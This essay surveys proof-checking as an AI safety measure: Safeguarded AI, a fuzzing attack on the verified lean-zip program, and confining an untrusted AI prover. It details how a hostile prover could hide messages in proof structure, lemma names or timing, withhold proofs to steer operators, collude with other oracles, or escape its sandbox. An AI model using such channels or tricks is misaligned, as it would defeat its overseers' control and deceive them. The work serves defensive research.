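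Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply proof checking far beyond memory safety. They propose *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks for a proof of compliance before it allows a physical action. A DNA synthesis machine would not make a molecule without a proof of safety, and the processors that run AI systems would run only programs that carry the required proofs. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs. People would remain responsible for the specifications, and AI systems would help make them complete.

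Their main argument is that an AI system, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". The claim about falsehoods is true of a consistent logic, but the Collatz "disproof" shows that a real checker can accept a falsehood. The claim about impossible actions holds only if the mathematics describes the actual machine.

The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government research agency, takes a related approach. In its thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposes a *gatekeeper*, an AI-based safeguard that keeps an autonomous AI system within agreed limits. It would take three kinds of work to build one:

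- AI systems help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and define within it what counts as safe.
- Other AI systems search for proofs that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below some limit. A formally verified checker then checks these proofs.
- Developers train the system that will do the actual job in a way that makes it easier to prove things about.

Dalrymple argues for proofs because testers can try only a finite set of questions. Even if they find nothing wrong, a user may still find a prompt that they missed. A proof could cover an infinite range of starting conditions. He suggests early uses such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and improving clinical trials. These are sensible choices because engineers and statisticians already have mathematical models of them.

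### When the model of the world is wrong

Critics of these proposals object that a proof about the physical world is really a proof about a model of it. Suppose a prover supplies a flight plan for a drone, with a proof that the drone will stay at least 10 metres from people if the wind stays below 15 metres per second. If a stronger gust blows the drone into a crowd, the proof is still valid, but its assumption about the wind did not hold.

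The size of this problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. Without further information about what happens in that case, the best overall guarantee is

0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001,

or about 1%. A better proof that reduced the first number to one in a billion would make almost no difference. A hostile AI system could make matters worse by looking for plans that are safe in the model and dangerous in reality, much as a hostile prover looks for the one unusual proof that exploits a bug.

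The specification can be wrong too. "Stay 10 metres from people" is fairly easy to formalise, but "do no harm" would require someone to say which arrangements of the physical world count as harmful. If the system is a large neural network, predicting its behaviour may be too hard even with a perfect specification.

Dalrymple partly anticipates this. He says that teams of people must audit the models, which therefore have to be written in a language that people can understand. Auditing should work better for a model of an electricity grid than for one of a living cell or a society. It is also difficult if the AI systems that help to write the models are untrustworthy.

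Omohundro replied to such objections by narrowing the claim. He said he aimed to protect infrastructure from attack by AI systems, not to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. The method is to design software, cryptography and hardware so that a specified class of attackers provably can't break specified safety rules. People already do this by hand when the stakes are high, and he expects AI systems to make it fast and cheap. He also considers it a hugely important pattern to use an untrusted AI system's designs after a trusted system has checked their proofs.

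This reply is convincing for software, where a specification can describe almost everything that matters, but weaker for hardware. For example, Omohundro wants proofs that a device leaks no signals to an attacker's sensors, and these would again depend on a physical model and on a correct guess about which sensors the attacker has. He also conceded that an AI system might operate outside the protected infrastructure, and thought the period before such protection is complete would be the most dangerous.

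### A verified program under attack: lean-zip

An experiment in April 2026 tested how reliable a proof about software is. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean program that compresses and decompresses files, and had proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

That theorem would also be true of a program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged. It applies only to files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made in some other way. Lean-zip has further proofs about its compression format and methods, but the example shows that what an accepted proof guarantees depends heavily on which theorem was chosen.

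kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the attack. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude then set up 16 *fuzzers*, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for failures. In about 19 hours they made 105,823,818 runs and found four inputs that crashed the program. None of the crashes came from a memory error in the verified code. This is an impressive result, although such tools mainly look for crashes and memory errors and could miss a wrong answer that causes neither.

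Two faults outside the proofs caused the crashes. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. Each archive lists the sizes of the files inside it, and lean-zip used these sizes without checking them. A 156-byte archive could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the actual file.

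The second fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic in which 2⁶⁴ wraps around to 0. For the largest possible request, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far larger, and a program could write past the end. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it could affect even Lean programs whose own code had a complete proof.

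kirancodes.me compares this with a 2011 study of the verified compiler CompCert, in which researchers found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages but did find some in an unverified part. Lean-zip's agents left the archive reader without theorems, and there is no sign that they did so on purpose. A hostile prover could do so deliberately, by putting a flaw in whichever part of a program the specification fails to mention. People who ask such a prover for software therefore need a specification that covers the whole program, including how it handles malformed input and how much memory it may use.

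## What can leave the sandbox when the checker is the only exit

A proof can be correct and still be dangerous to release. A sound checker can test a proof's *validity*, meaning whether it establishes its statement. *Confinement* means that the prover cannot use what leaves the sandbox to influence people or machines outside. The last premise of the argument for putting a prover behind a checker concerns confinement, and whether it holds depends on what the operators release after a proof passes and what else gets out while the prover is running.

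### How a correct proof can carry a message

Most theorems have many correct proofs, and the prover chooses which one to submit. Suppose a proof uses two lemmas and neither depends on the other. The prover can put either lemma first, and the checker will accept both orders, so the order can carry one bit to anyone who knows the code. Twenty such lemmas can go in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is enough for 61 bits, or about a dozen letters of text.

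The prover can also send messages in plain English, because a proof export keeps the names of lemmas and definitions. For example, it could name a lemma `release_me_and_I_will_cure_cancer`, and anyone who opens the file could read the offer, even though the file contains no code to run.

A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* warned that an AI could provide correct information while making every other choice about it to work against the reader. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that a filter based on machine-checkable proofs would probably still have vulnerabilities, especially if people see the outputs, and it mostly assumes that reading what a hostile superintelligence would write is always fatal. That assumption seems too cautious for a five-line proof, which has little room for a message, but sensible for one of 17 million lines.

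### How much information each output releases

An output that can take M different values carries at most log₂ M bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this fact to limit what an AI agent can leak. A trusted program converts whatever the agent produces into one item from a fixed list, and the length of the list sets the limit. By the *data-processing inequality*, later processing of that item can't add information about what the agent produced. Unusually for a safety measure, this limit holds however clever the AI system is.

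| What the operators release | Most it can carry | What the prover can choose |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on one fixed statement | 1 bit | Whether to submit a proof it has found |
| A verdict on a fixed statement and its negation | log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits | Whether to submit a proof it has found |
| Verdicts on n fixed statements | n bits | Which of its proofs to submit |
| A proof file of one gigabyte | 8 billion bits | Names, order, lemmas and method |
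| A program with a proof | 8 bits per byte of both files | Everything the specification leaves open, including how the program behaves later |
| A theorem the prover picked, with a proof | 8 bits per byte of both files | The subject as well as the proof |

When the operators ask about a statement and its negation, the three possible results are proved, disproved and neither. The operators can therefore learn up to 1.58 bits, but the prover controls at most one bit. In a consistent logic, at most one of the two has a proof, so a prover that has found it can only choose whether to submit it.

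The number of bits that leave the sandbox limits how long a message can be, but not how much harm it can do. One bit matters a great deal if the operators have promised to start a new reactor as soon as a proof passes. With a one-bit output, though, they can think through both possibilities beforehand. Ten verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have over a billion, so nobody could plan for each of them.

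*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows how individually safe answers can combine into an unsafe one. Its *low-bandwidth oracle* is a question-answering AI that picks its answer from a list people believe to be safe. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. But nobody has judged the 10-bit combinations safe, and the two oracles could collude to produce a harmful one.

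Armstrong and O'Rourke want each oracle to maximize only the reward for its current answer, and want people to determine that reward before asking the next question. A proof checker makes this easier because it can evaluate each proof as soon as it arrives. Resetting the system after each question, a precaution Sarma and Hay list, would also stop it from carrying out a plan across several answers.

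### When the prover withholds a proof

A checker stops the prover from passing off a false statement as proved, but it can't make the prover submit a proof. If no proof arrives, the statement may be false, or it may be true but either impossible to prove from the axioms or too hard for this prover. The prover may also be withholding a proof. Operators therefore shouldn't treat "not proved" as evidence that the statement is false.

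A prover could steer people by withholding proofs. Suppose engineers have eight designs for a valve and ask for a separate proof that each one meets their safety rule. All eight meet it, but the prover submits a proof only for design 6, so the engineers build design 6. The proof is correct, but the prover has made their choice for them, with 3 bits of influence. If design 6 has a weakness that the rule doesn't cover, building it could be a serious mistake.

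Paul Christiano tried to solve this with incentives in his 2010 post about a genie in a bottle. The owner frees a genie that supplies a proof, destroys one that fails, and summons a new genie for every question. If each genie cares about its own release more than anything, it will submit a proof whenever it can. Commenters objected that the genies might coordinate without communicating. Each could work out that the others were reasoning the same way, and withhold harmless proofs so that only a proof with a dangerous message gets through. Christiano first replied that no genie would sacrifice itself for another, but later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

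Armstrong and O'Rourke propose another design, the *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a reward only on a small random share of its runs. On those runs, an automatic system scores the answer and nobody reads it. On all other runs, the oracle gets no reward, and people read its answer after shutting it down. With a prover, the checker could do the scoring. A prover that only maximizes reward should then submit every proof it finds, because any run might be scored. It would also gain nothing by hiding a message, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

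Both designs require the operators to know what goal the prover pursues. Developers choose what they reward in training, but they can't yet confirm that a trained model pursues that reward and nothing else. Operators are safer if they assume the prover will sometimes withhold proofs. For instance, they can fix their list of questions in advance, so that a missing proof doesn't affect what they ask next.

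### The provability oracle: safe but useless?

Alice and Bob argue about these limits in a dialogue about a system that proves theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. Alice proposes each restriction in response to Bob's previous objection.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | If its goals go wrong, it may want to do something else |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Currents in its circuits could affect the radio waves that leave |
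| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
| Nobody tells it about humans | It may deduce a lot from its own code |
| It answers with only a few bits | It can signal through the timing of the answer |
| The answer comes at a fixed time | A few bits can't achieve anything interesting |
| People ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI | They can't trust the answer, which may steer them towards a hostile future AI |
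| It proves theorems chosen beforehand, and a verifier outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | This might work, but it is useless |

Most of Alice's restrictions reduce how much the AI can communicate. Her last one also removes the need to trust the answer, because a verifier can check proofs but not policy advice.

Alice and Bob then argue about how useful the system would be. Alice suggests asking it whether set theory proves the Riemann Hypothesis, and thinks it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob asks how that would save the world. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI safe, and says its researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they need. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems. The box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only perhaps a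 week or a month. If the AI suggested the theorems instead, it would regain a rich output channel and might slip a trap into the design of a future AI.

The AI-written proofs of 2026 support Alice's claim about mathematics, but they don't answer Bob's question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* supports his position, arguing that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI.

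The best reply to Bob is that people sometimes do know which theorem they need, particularly about software. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a LessWrong post, suggests using AI provers to help secure critical infrastructure, such as SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. This would make it harder for an escaped AI system to take over other machines. The post limits the proposal to programs whose correct behaviour can be expressed in a formal logic, and predicts that specifications of human values would fail under pressure from a clever system.

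Some of this work needs only one bit of output from the prover's sandbox. If programmers have written a new version of SSH and a specification for it, they only need to know whether the program meets the specification. They can delete the proof and still use the program, because they wrote it themselves. If the prover fails to find a proof or withholds one, they have lost only time. A prover that returns only a verdict is useful for confirming people's own designs, but they can't use it to fix a faulty program or decide what to build.

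### Questions whose answers have certificates

A proposal published on LessWrong in 2022 applies the same design to more than theorems. It covers any question in NP, because a program can check the certificate for a "yes" much as it checks a proof. For example, engineers might ask whether a circuit with at most 50 logic gates can do the job of their existing one, which has 8 inputs. The procedure has four steps:

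1. The engineers write a program that tests any proposed circuit. It counts the gates and compares the outputs with those of the existing circuit on all 256 possible inputs.
2. The prover searches for a circuit that passes.
3. The testing program runs on whatever the prover submits and outputs 1 or 0.
4. The operators delete the submission.

The verifier only has to run a short test and be free of bugs. But the engineers would learn only that a better circuit exists, and they presumably want the circuit itself. If they let the prover output one, it could choose any circuit that passes the test.

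Christiano's 2010 post describes a way to keep the prover from choosing among valid answers. The operators ask for the answer one bit at a time, using yes-or-no questions that each have only one correct reply. Suppose the answer has 4 bits, and the only valid ones are 0110, 1011 and 1110. The operators ask whether a valid answer starts with 0 (yes), then 00 (no), 010 (no) and 0110 (yes). This gives them 0110, the first valid answer in numerical order, even if the prover would have selected 1110. If the prover answers honestly, it chooses none of the four bits they learn.

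This takes up to two questions per bit, or 16 billion for a gigabyte. Christiano also outlines a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long:

- The operators find the length of the shortest proof by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. This takes about 40 questions, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.
- They add random conditions, each of which about half of all candidates satisfy. If 1,000 proofs of that length exist, about ten conditions will leave only one. A second halving search finds the right number of conditions in about 40 more questions.
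- In the last round they let the whole proof out, because only one message can satisfy all the conditions.

A prover can defeat both methods by withholding solutions. In the 4-bit example, a prover that pretends to find no solution starting with 0 steers the operators to one starting with 1. Even with an honest prover, an ordinary solution may be harmful. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. Choosing a solution at random doesn't help if the specification omits a requirement that important.

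### Interactive proofs

To stop false denials, the operators also need a proof of every "no". A "yes" has a short certificate, but no one knows of a general way to give a short certificate that no valid answer starts with 0. The 2022 proposal uses *interactive proofs* instead. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks the prover random questions that the prover can't predict, and checks the answers. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest one has only a small chance of convincing it of a false claim.

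A small case of the *sum-check* protocol shows how this works. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the formula "x and y" is never true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes x × y. A formula is never true exactly when its values over all combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 0, so the prover is claiming a total of 0. The real total is 1, because x × y is 1 when x and y are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic below uses remainders after division by the prime number 101.

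1. The verifier asks for a line that gives, for every value of x, the total over y = 0 and y = 1. The correct line is x × 0 + x × 1 = x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends a line that is always 0.
2. The verifier picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 37. The correct line has the value 37 there, but the prover's has the value 0. Two different lines meet at most once, so the chance that they agree at a random point is at most 1 in 101.
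3. The verifier asks for the line in y when x = 37. The correct one is 37y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 37. They have to add up to 0 to match the previous answer, so the prover must send another wrong line.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 58, and calculates 37 × 58 itself. The remainder is 25. It accepts only if the prover's line also gives 25, which again happens with a chance of at most 1 in 101.

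The lie therefore succeeds at most about 2% of the time, and a larger prime makes the chance negligible. Longer formulas produce curves instead of lines, but the argument is similar. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds instead of adding up 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) values. It must do simple arithmetic, keep its random numbers secret until it uses them, and evaluate the formula at one point.

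Methods of this kind can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the prover has to prove every "yes" and "no", it can't steer the search towards a different answer and can only refuse to continue. The 2022 proposal still describes refusal as a potentially fatal problem, because a prover could refuse strategically to influence what people ask next. It also isn't clear how much extra work the protocol would require of the prover.

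### When the answer depends on people or databases

Some existing interactive proofs are *doubly efficient*, meaning that an honest prover needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the verifier needs much less. These protocols work for calculations that can be fully written out in mathematics. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends them to calculations that also consult an *oracle*, here meaning an outside source such as a person's judgement or a large database. Earlier proposals had two AI models debate each other, which works only if the models are equally able and one is truthful. The new protocols use a single prover that nobody has to trust.

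Their simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The prover lists every question that the calculation puts to the oracle, with the answers, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the calculation gives the claimed result when it uses the answers on the list.
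3. The verifier picks some entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the real oracle and accepts if all the answers match.

This works only if the calculation is *robust*, meaning its result doesn't change when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose it can tolerate errors in 1% of them. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, the chance that 500 random checks all miss the errors is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The verifier needs only 500 checks even if the list has a million entries. Without robustness or some other helpful structure, no such shortcut exists in general, because the result may depend on every answer.

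Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for oracles whose answers follow a simple enough polynomial. Much like the sum-check protocol, it works because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. The verifier needs to query the oracle only once.

Both protocols assume that the prover can't break the cryptography in a reasonable time. For robust calculations, Chen and colleagues have another version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it needs more rounds and usually more questions. That version seems better for a prover that may be far more capable than its operators.

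These results are about validity and help much less with confinement. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an AI writes a legal contract and human experts judge whether each passage is correct. The experts would have to read text that the prover wrote, so the prover could try to manipulate them. A contract also may not be robust, since one bad clause can ruin it. Someone who checks 100 of 1,000 clauses at random has a 90% chance of missing a single bad one.

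### Routes the checker doesn't control

A checker controls what the operators release on purpose, but a running program affects its surroundings in many other ways. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to its owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- *Storage*: the program writes to a file or some other place that its owner can read later. It can even send a bit by opening or not opening a shared file, because the owner gets an error when the file is in use.
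- *Legitimate channels*: the program hides information in something it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services.
- *Covert channels*: the program uses something that nobody designed for communication. For example, it can work harder at some moments than at others, and its owner can watch how much the rest of the system slows down.

With a sandboxed prover, the operators worry about messages from the prover itself, but the routes are the same. The verdict is the legitimate channel, and a checker can reduce it to one bit. But if the prover can choose when the verdict appears, to the nearest millisecond within ten minutes, it has 600,000 possible times, which add about 19 bits. An error message such as "Rejected at line 4,812" can also leak information, because it includes a number that the prover picked.

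Lampson pointed out that a covert channel can work even if the program's effect on the system is tiny, because the sender can encode a message to survive the noise. At one bit every 100 seconds, a prover could send about 6,000 bits in a week, roughly a paragraph of text. The message still needs a receiver, and an operator who glances at an electricity meter won't decode it by accident, but another AI system with access to the same readings might.

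His strictest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program from calling any other program. He considered this impractical, since even reading input or using memory involves the operating system. His alternative, *masking*, lets the person running the program decide in advance everything that could go into each channel. The operating system must enforce this, for example by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Where that is too inefficient, he suggested limiting how fast information can leak. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

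According to slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply that closing timing channels would require each program to see a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. He concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". That objection was strong for a computer shared by many people, but it is much weaker for a dedicated machine that answers one important question a day.

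A prover that breaks out of its sandbox doesn't need a subtle channel. In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and reached outside systems. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that a small piece of software through which AI agents act allows only permitted actions, whatever the AI chooses to do. Their guarantee holds only if every effect on the outside world goes through that software. The proof doesn't cover the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, and the paper cites a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly ten years. Likewise, a proof checker can be the sole exit only if the sandbox has no other holes.

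Formal verification can also make the sandbox stronger. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, which the company announced in 2025 and verified with Isabelle. This software keeps cloud customers' data separate. But such proofs rely on a description of the hardware, and real hardware may leak information in ways the description omits. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably escape even a formally verified box through such side channels. The post's bet is that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs well before they become that dangerous, and it treats verification as one of several layers of defence.

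In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed a more drastic sandbox based on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The machine running the prover would handle only encrypted values and carry out the same steps whatever those values were, so the prover could no longer signal through timing or workload. Someone with the key would decrypt only the verified result. The main drawback is that calculating with encrypted numbers takes far longer than ordinary calculation.

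### What it costs to close the remaining routes

A fixed response time removes the 19 bits of timing information. The delay has to cover the checking as well as the search, because the prover can also submit a proof that takes unusually long to check. A one-week delay allows for proofs that a one-hour delay would cut off, but the operators then wait a week even for easy answers. They can choose a different delay for each question, as long as they do so before the prover starts.

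Deleting the proof leaves only the verdict, but it also prevents later rechecks, which are a good way to catch checker bugs. When a proof is public, anyone can run it through new checkers for years afterwards. If the operators delete a proof and someone later finds a bug in their checker, they can't tell whether that proof exploited it. They could instead keep an encrypted copy that only checkers ever process, with each recheck releasing just one more bit. Mathematicians would still lose the ideas in the proof, which they often value more than the verdict.

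Rewriting the proof in a standard form is a compromise for people who need to read it. A program could replace every name with a number, put independent lemmas in a fixed order and delete any that the proof doesn't use. This would remove the 61 bits in the order of the 20 lemmas and any messages in their names. The checker can confirm that the rewritten proof is still valid, but users have to trust the program to remove the prover's choices.

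Rewriting can't remove all of those choices. If the prover could have used either of two arguments at each of 100 places, the rewritten proof can still carry 100 bits. To remove those bits, the program would have to turn every correct proof of a theorem into the same one, such as the shortest. Finding the shortest proof can be as hard as proving the theorem.

The operators could also release only hints. Suppose the prover may name ten theorems from a trusted library of 100,000, and a weaker, trusted tool then searches for a proof using them. The hints carry at most 166 bits. By the data-processing inequality, the resulting proof can't contain more of the prover's information than that, however long it is. This would work only for theorems that the weaker tool can prove with ten hints, which probably excludes anything like the Riemann Hypothesis.
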